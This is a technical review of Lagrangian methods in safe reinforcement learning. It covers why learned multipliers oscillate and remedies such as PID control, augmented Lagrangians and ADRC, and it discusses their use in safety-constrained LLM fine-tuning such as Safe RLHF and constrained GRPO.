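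Without mixtures, there can be a gap between the best feasible value and the value of the dual problem. In Ramirez and colleagues' cos/sin example, the lowest feasible value of cos(x) is 0.87, but the dual value is 0.5, which only the coin toss described earlier could achieve.

For the robot, D(λ) is 1 − 0.9λ when λ is below 1 and 0.1λ when it is above. Its minimum is 0.10, at λ = 1, which equals the best feasible reward, so the duality gap is zero, as the theorem implies. But at λ = 1 every p scores the same, as it did with a fixed coefficient of 1, so solving the dual problem exactly gives the correct multiplier and value but does not determine the policy.

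Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, who had proved the theorem two years earlier, explained this in their paper on state augmentation. The best feasible policies always maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too. If there is only one maximiser, the policies approach it as the multiplier converges. With the multiplier fixed, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary Markov decision problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. So if only a randomised policy can solve the constrained problem, there must be at least two maximisers, and the method can jump between them.

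Paternain and colleagues extended the theorem to neural networks. If a network can approximate any policy to within an error ε, the loss in value is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. They also proved that D(λ) converges under alternating updates, assuming that each policy update gets within a fixed error of the best policy for the current multiplier. This result doesn't bound the cost of the latest policy. They acknowledge that most networks in use can't approximate every policy, because these networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance.

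Their experiment used a grid with two bridges. The shorter path crossed an unsafe bridge, which the system had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. The gap effectively vanished when they computed the best policy exactly for each multiplier, and shrank more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update. Policies that had to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike had larger gaps, and the coarsest never learned the task.

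The theorem also assumes that the environment's transition probabilities are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which they are known only to lie in a range. The duality gap is then positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

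The robot in the ten-step cycle switches routes instantly, but a neural network changes gradually. The standard account of how a gradually changing system interacts with its multiplier comes from Platt and Barr (1987), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*. They considered minimising a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, with x moving downhill on f + λg while λ grows at the rate g(x). Combining the two rules gives an equation of motion:

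acceleration of x + A × (velocity of x) + g(x)∇g(x) = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This equation describes a weight on a spring. The last term on the left is the spring, which pulls x back towards the constraint more strongly the further away x is. A measures the curvature of the combined objective and acts as friction. If A is positive and x and λ stay bounded, x swings around the constraint with decreasing amplitude and comes to rest at a solution. Platt and Barr found that weighting the constraint more heavily makes the swings faster and eventually slows convergence.

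Nothing damps the delivery robot's oscillations, because its reward and cost are both linear in p. If p changes at the rate 1 − λ and λ at the rate p − 0.1, the acceleration of p is −(p − 0.1). If p started at 0.15 with λ at its correct value of 1, p would swing between 0.05 and 0.15 forever. Platt and Barr saw the same behaviour when they used a network with a linear objective to recover a coded signal from noise. The oscillations didn't die down until they added a quadratic penalty.

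Friction can be negative. In the cos/sin example, A is about −1.15 at the solution, so friction speeds x up instead of slowing it down. Plain updates therefore don't converge on that problem. Ramirez and colleagues attribute this failure to the Lagrangian being concave in x for every multiplier.

The multiplier oscillates because it accumulates violations. It keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. It therefore peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit, and its high value pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then falls as long as the cost stays below the limit, and is at its lowest when the cost returns to it.

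In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised this as integral control, the engineering term for a controller that responds only to accumulated error. They trained a simulated robot to press buttons under a cost limit of 200, and both the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training. The multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as the spring equation predicts.

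A policy that responds slowly makes the overshoot worse. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues repeated the monitoring task with gradient steps instead of optimal responses. After about 382,000 rounds of experience, the multiplier passed the point at which the policy should have switched, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept climbing in the meantime, so the temporary violation was larger than with a policy that responded immediately.

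Updating the multiplier more slowly gives the policy time to catch up, and convergence proofs often rely on this. But as Stooke and colleagues point out, many policies may then violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect. A very slow multiplier may never reach the right value. In Ramirez and colleagues' classification test, only the five smallest step sizes missed the target. Starting from the correct multiplier doesn't avoid the problem, because the policy is only partly trained at that point and its cost will move the multiplier away.

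The best learning rate for the policy depends on the size of the multiplier. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated car with the multiplier fixed at 1 and then at 5. At 1, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, which left the policy over the cost limit. At 5, 0.0003 worked better. A larger multiplier makes the combined objective steeper, so the same learning rate changes the policy more abruptly. If the multiplier moves between 1 and 5 during training, a fixed learning rate will therefore be unsuitable part of the time.

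Noise can disturb a system that has already reached the solution. Suppose the robot is at p = 0.10 with λ = 1, and training measures its cost over 100 trips. If 13 of them happen to be short, the multiplier rises to 1.015, and the robot's best response is to give up the short route. Ramirez and colleagues warn that multipliers fluctuate instead of settling when training estimates costs from small batches of data.

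Some methods learn a separate multiplier for each state to enforce a limit at every step. A second neural network usually supplies these multipliers, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this aggravates the oscillation. The network may generalise a penalty from a hazard to the safe area around it. It may also lose valid penalties when the policy stops visiting the states where they apply. The paper also describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier.

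### Evidence from 2,480 training runs

In the March 2026 version of their study, Spoor and colleagues compared three ways of setting the multiplier: a fixed value read off the measured reward-cost frontier, the gradient update given above, and a PID update, which adds terms for the current violation and its rate of change. All three used PPO to update the policy.

The eight tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In four, a simple robot had to steer around hazards, and in the other four, a jointed robot had to run as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. Each steering task was run with cost limits of 10 and 25, and each running task with limits of 25 and 400. Each combination of task, limit and method had ten random seeds, and each run lasted 35 million steps. Including the runs at 25 fixed weights that mapped the frontiers, there were 8 × (25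 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs.

Two of the steering tasks show how differently the methods can behave. In PointGoal, the robot must reach a series of target positions. PointCircle is the circling task described earlier. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Task | Limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
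| PointGoal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| PointCircle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| PointCircle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |

In PointGoal, the methods that met the lower cost limit earned less than a third of the reward they earned when the limit was 25. The PID update earned far more under the lower limit but incurred almost three times the permitted cost. At the limit of 25, no method complied on average, although two exceeded it by only about 2 per cent.

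The PID result at the lower limit looks more like the effect of a slow multiplier than an oscillating one. The study used a gain of 0.0001 on accumulated violations, so an excess cost of 17 would add 0.0017 to the multiplier at each update. The fixed multiplier for this task and limit was 4.67. If the PID multiplier changed once per 20,000-step round of training, that excess would add only about 3 to it over the whole run.

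In PointCircle, every method stayed within both cost limits, and raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased the best reward by only about 6 per cent. A method could therefore finish far below the limit and lose little reward. With the limit at 25, the fixed multiplier finished at a cost of 4.8 and still achieved almost as much reward as the PID update.

The gradient update complied on average in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, and the PID update and fixed multiplier in nine each. Among the methods that complied, the gradient update earned the highest reward in seven combinations, the PID update in six and the fixed multiplier in two. The ranking depended on the limit. In the four steering tasks, the gradient update came first in three at a limit of 10 and none at 25, while the PID update came first in none at 10 and three at 25. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule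 is consistently best, and recommend testing any such method at several limits.

A fixed multiplier also works poorly when its value is only roughly right. With a cost limit of 25, the fixed values ranged from 0.73 in a box-pushing task to 4.33 in a button-pressing task, so a value that suits one task can be badly wrong for another. Even values selected for a particular task often missed the limit. In the steering tasks, the same limit of 25 produced costs from 4.8 to 28.1. The researchers attribute some of these misses to smoothing the measured frontiers.

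Results also varied a lot between seeds. In PointCircle at a limit of 10, the gradient update's average cost was 9.6 with a standard deviation of 2.4. If the runs were roughly normally distributed, more than four in ten would have exceeded the limit. The variation was most extreme in a running task with a limit of 400, where the fixed multiplier's average cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need, since Lagrangian methods don't strictly enforce the limit they are given.

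These figures probably understate how much individual policies vary. Each run's reward and cost are averages over the last 5 per cent of training (1.75 million steps, or about 87 rounds of policy updates). A run that swung evenly above and below the limit during that period would appear to comply, just as the delivery robot's ten-step cycle averages exactly 0.10.

The comparison with PID control is also narrow, because the study tried only one PID setting, with the rate-of-change term set to zero, and used only PPO. In a preliminary test on PointCircle with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the frontier had a different shape and the trade-off was worse. The results therefore show the danger of relying on default settings more clearly than they show whether a well-tuned controller can stop the oscillation.

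## Methods that damp the oscillation

The plain multiplier update responds only to accumulated violations, so most remedies add a response to the current violation. Some add it to the multiplier and others to the objective that the policy maximises. Each remedy also adds settings that a developer has to choose.

### PID control

Stooke and colleagues, who introduced PID control for learned multipliers in 2020, set the multiplier with three terms:

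λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current violation, J_C − d; I is the running total of violations, which cannot fall below zero; and ∂ is the increase in J_C since the last update, or zero if J_C fell. The three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, are the new settings.

- The integral term, K_I·I, is the plain update with step size K_I. It is the only term that can keep the multiplier above zero once the cost is steady at the limit. The delivery robot needs λ = 1 at p = 0.10, where the other two terms are zero.
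- The proportional term, K_P·Δ, follows the violation without delay. It shrinks as soon as the cost starts to fall, so the multiplier peaks earlier.
- The derivative term, K_D·∂, responds to a rising cost even when the cost is still within the limit. It ignores falling costs so as not to discourage them.

The proportional term acts as friction. In the version of the robot where p changes gradually, at the rate 1 − λ, p swung between 0.05 and 0.15 forever under the plain update. With K_I = 1 and K_P = 1, p first falls to about 0.092, and each later swing is about a sixth as large as the one before. With K_P = 2, p returns to 0.10 without passing it. With K_P = 20, p doesn't pass 0.10 either, but its excess over 0.10 shrinks by only about 5 per cent per unit of time.

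Damping can also solve problems that the plain update cannot. In the cos/sin example, the curvature at the solution was about −1.15, which pushed x away. The proportional term adds K_P times the squared slope of the constraint. The squared slope is 0.75 at the solution, so K_P must exceed about 1.54 to offset the negative curvature. This fits the experiments of Ramirez and colleagues, where a controller with proportional and integral terms (PI control) found the correct x at every limit they tested if the damping was strong enough.

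However, friction only helps if the policy changes gradually. If the robot responds optimally to each multiplier, PI control changes the timing of the robot's route switches, but p still jumps between 0 and 1.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO on Safety Gym tasks. In one, a simulated four-legged robot pressed buttons under cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Cost oscillated under integral control alone with K_I = 0.01, and adding proportional control with K_P = 1 damped the oscillation. Derivative control slowed the cost's approach to the limit and prevented overshoot. A much larger integral gain, K_I = 0.1, also removed the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The proportional and derivative terms pass on noise in the latest cost measurement, so the researchers smoothed both, which adds another design choice.

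### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian method dates from 1969. It puts the response to the current violation into the policy's objective, as a quadratic penalty with weight c:

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (c/2)(J_C − d)²

For a cost limit, the two penalty terms together stop changing once the cost is below d − λ/c, so they don't push a compliant policy ever further from the limit. In the classic version, training maximises this objective fully and then updates the multiplier with step size c:

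λ ← max(0, λ + c(J_C − d))

Suppose the delivery robot starts with λ = 0 and c = 20. The first step is the same as under the quadratic penalty described earlier, so the robot chooses p = 0.15. The violation of 0.05 raises the multiplier to 20 × 0.05 = 1. In the second step, each extra short trip adds 1 to the reward and incurs a penalty of 1 + 20(p − 0.1), so the best p is 0.10. The violation is now zero, so the multiplier stays at 1 and p stays at 0.10.

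The combination works because the multiplier removes the violation that the quadratic penalty leaves, and the penalty gives the robot a single best p for each multiplier. Any weight c above about 1.1 brings the robot to 0.10 in the second step, so the exact value matters little here.

Noise also moves the policy less. If 13 of 100 measured trips happen to be short while the robot is at p = 0.10, the multiplier rises to 1.6, but the robot only moves to p = 0.07 instead of giving up the short route. This assumes that the noise affects the multiplier's update and not the policy's.

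### When PI control and the augmented Lagrangian coincide

The two methods are more alike than they look. When training takes a gradient step on the augmented Lagrangian, it weights the cost gradient by

λ + c(J_C − d)

PI control sets the multiplier to a running total of the violation plus a term proportional to the current violation. Optimistic ascent produces a multiplier of the same form. It adds ω times the latest change in the violation to each multiplier update, using that change as a forecast of the next one. Over training, these additions sum to ω times the current violation, so ω is equivalent to the proportional gain K_P.

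Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) proved theorems that make this resemblance precise in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. For equality constraints, which require a quantity to hit a target exactly, the methods produce the same sequence of models if ω and c are constant and equal and the starting multipliers differ by a set amount. This holds for any first-order optimizer, including Adam.

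The result is weaker for inequalities, such as cost limits. The methods apply the multiplier's floor of zero at different stages, so they can follow different paths. They share only their locally stable points, which are the solutions each method converges to if it starts close enough. The theorem also excludes the borderline case where the cost equals the limit but the correct multiplier is zero.

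In both cases, the equivalence requires exactly one gradient step on the policy for each multiplier update. With several steps, it holds only for the first. After that, PI control keeps the multiplier fixed and follows the plain Lagrangian, while the penalty in the augmented Lagrangian keeps adjusting to the changing cost. The extreme case is the robot that responds optimally. The augmented Lagrangian brings it to 0.10 in two steps, but PI control never settles it. Second-order methods, which use curvature as well as slope, also break the equivalence. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in these settings.

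PPO normally takes several gradient steps on each batch of data, so most PID experiments in safe reinforcement learning fall outside the theorem. The theorem explains why PI control can damp oscillation, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular PPO run will settle.

The equivalence gives PI control some theory it lacked. With a large enough ω, it can converge to every well-behaved local solution of the constrained problem, and only to such solutions. Above some threshold, oscillation near the solution disappears. But the threshold depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance, and a value far above it slows convergence, as K_P = 20 did for the robot. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest borrowing the schedules engineers use for c, such as raising it whenever violations aren't shrinking fast enough.

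### Optimistic updates for language models

Last-iterate convergence means that the latest policy and multiplier approach the solution, not just their averages over the run. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) sought this guarantee for language models in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*.

The difficulty appears in a simple problem where one player changes x to raise the product xy and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the solution grows by 0.5 per cent per step, or about 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

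In their method, each round first predicts the next policy and multiplier. It then uses the predicted multiplier to update the actual policy, and the predicted policy to update the actual multiplier. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- Some policy meets every constraint with room to spare.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The reference model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability.

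If training can also compute the best answer probabilities exactly, the latest policy and multiplier converge to the solution at a geometric rate. This requires step sizes that suit the size of the rewards and the number of constraints.

A real language model can't set each answer's probability separately, because all the probabilities depend on shared parameters. For such policies, the theorem guarantees only that training ends up in a neighbourhood of the best policy the network can represent. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the error in each policy update and on the minimum answer probability. Larger batches reduce the sampling error, but the minimum probability is tiny for long answers, so the neighbourhood may not be small.

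Li and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem much like the delivery robot's. The problem had two possible answers, and the one with the higher reward could appear at most 30 per cent of the time. Ordinary updates kept oscillating, while optimistic ones converged.

They then fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They updated the policy with ordinary PPO and made only the multiplier's update optimistic, replacing the latest gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1). This version met the safety constraint and scored higher than the ordinary version on both helpfulness and safety. However, they had deliberately chosen step sizes large enough to destabilise the ordinary version. The experiment shows that the optimistic version can work with large step sizes, but not that it outperforms the ordinary version at moderate ones.

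### Active disturbance rejection control

PID control aims at the final limit from the start of training, when the policy may be far from it. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed this with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything the controller can't model as a single disturbance, then estimates and cancels it.

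The method has two new parts. The first is a moving target that starts at the current cost and tightens smoothly to the limit at a speed set by a parameter c_r. If the cost starts steady at 100, the limit is 25 and c_r is 0.1, the target is about 55 after 20 time steps and 28 after 50. The second part is an observer, which keeps a running estimate of how the cost is changing for reasons other than the multiplier.

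Combining these parts gives a PID formula for the gap between the cost and the moving target, plus a small correction for the target's acceleration. The formula's gains depend on two fixed settings and on the observer's gain, which the software recalculates during training based on how sharply the cost has been changing. When the target and the observer's gain are fixed, the method reduces to PID control.

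Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on simulated driving tasks, using PPO and five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of training episodes in which cost exceeded the limit.

| Task | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8 | 85.1 | 50.2 |
| CarCircle | 46.7 | 52.8 | 21.4 |
| CarPush | 68.5 | 62.4 | 42.2 |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
| RacecarPush | 57.9 | 70.8 | 47.3 |

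ADRC had the lowest rate in every task, while PID did worse than the plain update in two of them. These figures come from training, not from the finished policy. Even with ADRC, the average cost during training stayed above the limit of 25 in every task except CarCircle.

Both new parts seem to contribute. In a separate test on RacecarGoal, PID had a violation rate of 79.3 per cent and ADRC 33.1 per cent. Removing one part at a time from ADRC raised the rate to 54.1 or 65.4 per cent, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which part.

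The researchers also tested finished policies on two tasks with speed limits. With PPO, ADRC reduced the violation rate from 28.0 to 14.2 per cent for a swimming robot and from 30.0 to 24.6 per cent for a hopping one, with similar rewards. But a lower violation rate may only mean that a policy is more cautious. When they trained the hopping robot with trust region policy optimization, violations during training fell from 39.3 to 0.9 per cent, while the average constraint cost halved and the reward fell by a quarter.

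### Structural dual adaptation

In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise how the multiplier λ responds to cost. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the minimising λ jumps from zero to its largest permitted value as the cost crosses the limit. The plain update avoids this jump only by taking small steps.

Their method, SDLA, adds a curved term, λ²/(2β), so that an intermediate value can be best. It then solves for the multiplier afresh from each batch of episodes:

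λ = β(J_C + m(λ) − d), kept between 0 and λ_max

Here m(λ) is a second average of the cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty, with a temperature, τ, controlling how much more. Since λ appears on both sides, the software finds it by a short numerical search, which needs no step size. If every episode has the same cost, the multiplier becomes positive once the cost passes half the limit, well before any violation.

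The method therefore replaces the step size with β, τ and λ_max, and β can determine where the policy ends up. The delivery robot can settle between its two routes only if λ = 1. Both averages then equal p, so 1 = β(2p − 0.1). The robot settles at p = 0.15 with β = 5, at 0.10 with β = 10 and at 0.075 with β = 20. PID control has no such offset, because its integral term keeps growing until the violation disappears.

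Yu and colleagues prove that SDLA finds the best feasible policy if β equals the optimal multiplier divided by the weighted cost at the solution, neither of which is known before training. Their convergence proof also requires β to be small enough that the policy and the multiplier don't respond too strongly to each other.

The choice of β mattered less in their experiments. They varied β from 0.1 to infinity on a task in which Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, had to run under a speed constraint. The final cost stayed below the limit of 25 in every case, and the reward varied by less than 4 per cent. They did not test values below 0.1, where the formula predicts trouble.

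Compared with the plain method, SDLA reduced the share of training updates with excess cost from 38.7 to 6.7 per cent on Ant and from 41.7 to 13.0 per cent for a walking robot. The multiplier changed about ten times as much per update with SDLA as with the plain method, so the cost can become steadier even when the multiplier does not.

Starting the penalty early explains only part of the gain. The researchers compared SDLA with a version whose penalty also started at half the limit but didn't adapt to the current average cost. Over five runs each, this version exceeded the limit in 24.8 per cent of updates on Ant, against 6.7 per cent for SDLA. For a swimming robot, the figures were 74.1 and 27.1 per cent.

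Yu and colleagues also used HASARD, a benchmark in which the system sees its surroundings in first-person images. SDLA's average cost was within the limit in all 18 combinations of task and difficulty, while PID control exceeded the limit in nine, by at most 5 per cent. SDLA had a lower cost than PID in all 18 and a higher reward in 17. PID was therefore short of the reward-cost frontier in those 17, so the difference isn't only because the methods stopped at different points relative to the limit. The PID results came from archived runs, which makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to the multiplier.

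### A multiplier for every state

When a neural network supplies a multiplier for each state, penalties spread from hazards to nearby safe states because the same weights produce every multiplier. The policy then changes which states it visits, which changes the data for the next multiplier update.

The size of each change in a multiplier is also hard to control, because it depends on how sensitive that output is to the weights. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (ALaM for short) addresses this by first calculating the multiplier that each state x should have:

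target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

Here ρ is the weight of a quadratic penalty, and F(x) measures future violations starting from x. The network then learns to reproduce these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning. The quadratic penalty acts on the policy directly, so it can respond to a violation before the network has learned the targets.

The method needs a starting value for ρ, a growth factor, a cap and a delay between multiplier updates. It raises ρ whenever the average violation exceeds 1/ρ. The researchers prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the sequence approaches is optimal. The proof assumes that reward is concave and F convex in the policy, that the network can represent any multiplier function exactly, and that each policy update finds the true optimum. Deep reinforcement learning generally guarantees none of these conditions. The researchers report that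 the method beat existing ones on both safety and reward.

In the practical version, F is the expected discounted number of future violations. F can't be negative, so the target for a state can't fall. This prevents the downward half of an oscillation, but it also means that the formula can't remove a penalty the network wrongly assigns to a safe state.

### Whether damping removes the tuning

The best evidence that damping makes tuning easier comes from Stooke and colleagues, who varied the integral gain, K_I, across several orders of magnitude on four Safety Gym tasks, with four runs per setting. Adding a proportional term reduced the total violation during training for values of K_I up to about 0.1, above which the integral term dominated. The choice of K_I therefore mattered less, although the researchers still set the gains by hand.

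The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the correct multiplier is ten times larger too, so unchanged gains are in effect ten times too small. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning curves in a simple navigation task then stayed almost the same across a hundredfold range of reward scales, which removed one reason to retune the gains.

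Other researchers found less benefit from PID. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduced a different safety method, compared PID with a plain multiplier and found no significant difference, even after extensive tuning. In a driving task, PID had a slightly lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but its worst one per cent of episodes had costs of at least 83, against 64 for the plain multiplier. Spoor and colleagues also got mixed results with a single PID setting.

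Zhang and colleagues tested PID's sensitivity to the derivative gain. On CarPush, the violation rate was 50.6 per cent with a gain of 1, 66.0 with 0.1, 67.3 with 0.01 and 99.8 with 0.001. On CarButton, all three gains they tried gave rates of about 99.8 per cent, so changing the gain didn't help. The jump to 99.8 per cent on CarPush is hard to attribute to the gain alone. At 0.001 the derivative term contributes almost nothing, yet the plain update, which has no derivative term, had a rate of 46.4 per cent in the same series of tests. The figures don't include the spread between seeds, so an unlucky run could account for some of the jump.

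Their own method varied at least as much. They argue that ADRC avoids the trial and error of PID tuning because the software calculates the observer's gain, but the developer still chooses the other settings. On CarPush, raising one control gain from 0.1 to 1 increased ADRC's violation rate from 16.3 to 86.1 per cent, worse than both PID and the plain update. Raising the speed of the moving target in equal steps from 0.05 to 0.25 gave rates of 44.7, 16.3, 56.7, 12.3 and 34.0 per cent. These irregular results suggest large chance differences between runs and give a developer little guidance on which value to choose. Changing a second control gain over a hundredfold range had much less effect, with rates between 15.1 and 16.3 per cent.

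Damping therefore moves much of the tuning to other settings, though mistakes in the new ones can do less harm. A wrong fixed penalty coefficient changes the problem that training solves, while a wrong PID gain leaves the cost limit unchanged but affects how quickly and steadily the policy approaches it, and whether it gets there. SDLA's β is an intermediate case because it can also change the final cost.

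## Lagrange multipliers in language-model fine-tuning

Most of the evidence on oscillating multipliers comes from simulated robots. Language models add difficulties because a learned model often has to estimate the cost, and the training method may rescale the scores in a way that changes a multiplier's effect.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues described Safe RLHF in 2023 as the first method to combine safe reinforcement learning with human feedback. PPO trains the language model to maximize its helpfulness score minus its harmfulness score times a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The average harmfulness score of recent answers determines each update of λ.

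A model whose answers have an average cost of zero, the border between harmless and harmful, could still give many harmful answers, so the method lets the developer set the limit on average cost below zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) lists a limit of −3 for the final Safe RLHF model.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and ran the procedure three times. In each round they collected new comparisons, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model again. From the second round on, they also added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the current model. Human judges rated 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers as harmful, and 2.45 per cent of the final model's. When people compared the two models' answers head to head, the final model scored 364 Elo points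 higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, equivalent to beating the original about 89 and 80 per cent of the time.

Three rounds of new data contributed to these gains, so they don't isolate the effect of the multiplier. A comparison with seven fixed weights does so better. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. The researchers tried no weight between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap. GPT-4 judged helpfulness and harmlessness, but the comparison didn't measure whether average cost ended at the limit.

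Safe RLHF also tested a safety classifier's output as the cost, which improved harmlessness much less than its own cost model did. Pandit and colleagues, however, later found that a new classifier outperformed the Safe RLHF cost model. The two teams used different classifiers and training data, so the quality of a particular cost model probably matters more than its type.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the formulation as the standard constrained objective and adds a cap on the multiplier. Its test used a model with only 70 million parameters.

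### Limits on the reward models themselves

A reward model only approximates what people want, so training that pushes its score past some point makes the answers worse. This is called reward-model over-optimization. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023) uses learned multipliers to stop training at that point.

Moskovitz and colleagues studied rewards that combine several reward models, each covering one aspect of quality. Each component has its own point of over-optimization, and they found that correlation between the components significantly affects where these points are. A developer therefore can't safely assume that results from testing each component alone will hold for the combination. The researchers' method sets a threshold for each component and uses the Lagrange multipliers as changing weights to keep each component within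 the range where it is a useful guide. They reported that this improved evaluation performance.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to set the threshold when there is a single reward model. The researchers first trained with PPO and no KL penalty, then plotted the reward model's scores against those of a more trusted "gold" model to find the point where the gold scores started to fall. They then trained the language model to reach the reward score at that point while staying as close as possible to the reference model. This reverses the usual setup by making the reward the constraint and the KL divergence the quantity to minimise.

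Finding the turning points takes extra training runs and a better judge than the reward model. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed an adaptive version that uses gradient-free optimization to look for these points during a single run.

### Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues added multipliers to GRPO, which scores each answer against others for the same prompt. Their method works as follows:

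1. Sample a group of answers to each prompt.
2. Give each answer a reward, and a cost of 1 for each constraint it violates or 0 if it complies.
3. Normalise the reward and each cost separately within the group, as GRPO normally does with a single reward.
4. Calculate each answer's advantage as the weighted normalised reward minus the weighted normalised costs.
5. Update the policy as in ordinary GRPO.
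6. Compare the violation rate across the batch with the limit for each constraint, and raise or lower its multiplier.

The weights on the reward and the costs always sum to 1, so a constraint can provide almost all of the training signal if necessary, but its multiplier can't grow without bound.

The important choice is in steps 3 and 4. It would seem simpler to combine the reward and costs into one score and then apply GRPO's normalisation to the total. But the standard deviation of the total depends on every multiplier, so changing one of them changes the effective weight of everything else. Girgis and colleagues show that the effective weight of a signal becomes

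multiplier × (standard deviation of the signal) / (standard deviation of the total)

A made-up group of four answers illustrates the problem. Each answer can be helpful (reward 1), unsafe (cost 1) and badly formatted (cost 1).

| Answer | Helpful | Unsafe | Badly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each signal has a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose that all three weights are 1, and that training then raises the safety multiplier to 3. (The weights in this illustration don't sum to 1, which keeps the effect of normalisation separate.)

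| Order of steps | Safety multiplier | Effective weight on helpfulness | On safety | On format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, then normalise | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Sum, then normalise | 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Normalise, then sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalise, then sum | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the scores are summed first, tripling the safety multiplier raises the weight on safety by only 57 per cent and nearly halves the weights on helpfulness and format. This side effect varies between groups. In a group where every answer is safe, the safety multiplier has no effect on the standard deviation, so helpfulness and format keep their full weight.

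The distortion is worst when only one signal varies within a group. If all the answers earn the same reward and differ only in safety, normalising the total gives safety an effective weight of 1, whether the multiplier is 0.9 or 0.01. Normalising each signal before combining them keeps the weight equal to the multiplier.

Normalising first has a side effect too: the penalty per violation grows as violations become rare. A single violation in a group of 16 gets a normalised cost of about +3.9, while a violation in an evenly split group gets +1. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalising first doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. The multiplier can adjust for the changing penalty, but it no longer equals the slope of the reward-cost frontier. Raising one multiplier also still takes weight from the others, because the weights sum to 1.

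### How closely Constrained GRPO met its limits

The first experiment used a 10 × 10 grid in which a simulated agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running down its battery. Each violation rate had a limit of 0.01. Over five random seeds, normalising first let both rates rise towards the limit and gave steadier learning. Summing first drove both rates almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small.

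A test with fixed weights showed the same pattern. When the scores were summed first, a lava weight of just 0.01 almost eliminated steps onto lava. The formula predicts this for groups in which the agent always reaches the goal or never does, because only the costs vary in those groups.

The second experiment fine-tuned a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan driving routes. The model had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and follow the direction of traffic, each at least 99 per cent of the time. The table shows compliance in the test's real driving scenes. The overall score ranges from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the plan breaks any of these rules or runs a red light.

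| Method | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Direction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 |
| Constrained GRPO, sum first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalise first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 |
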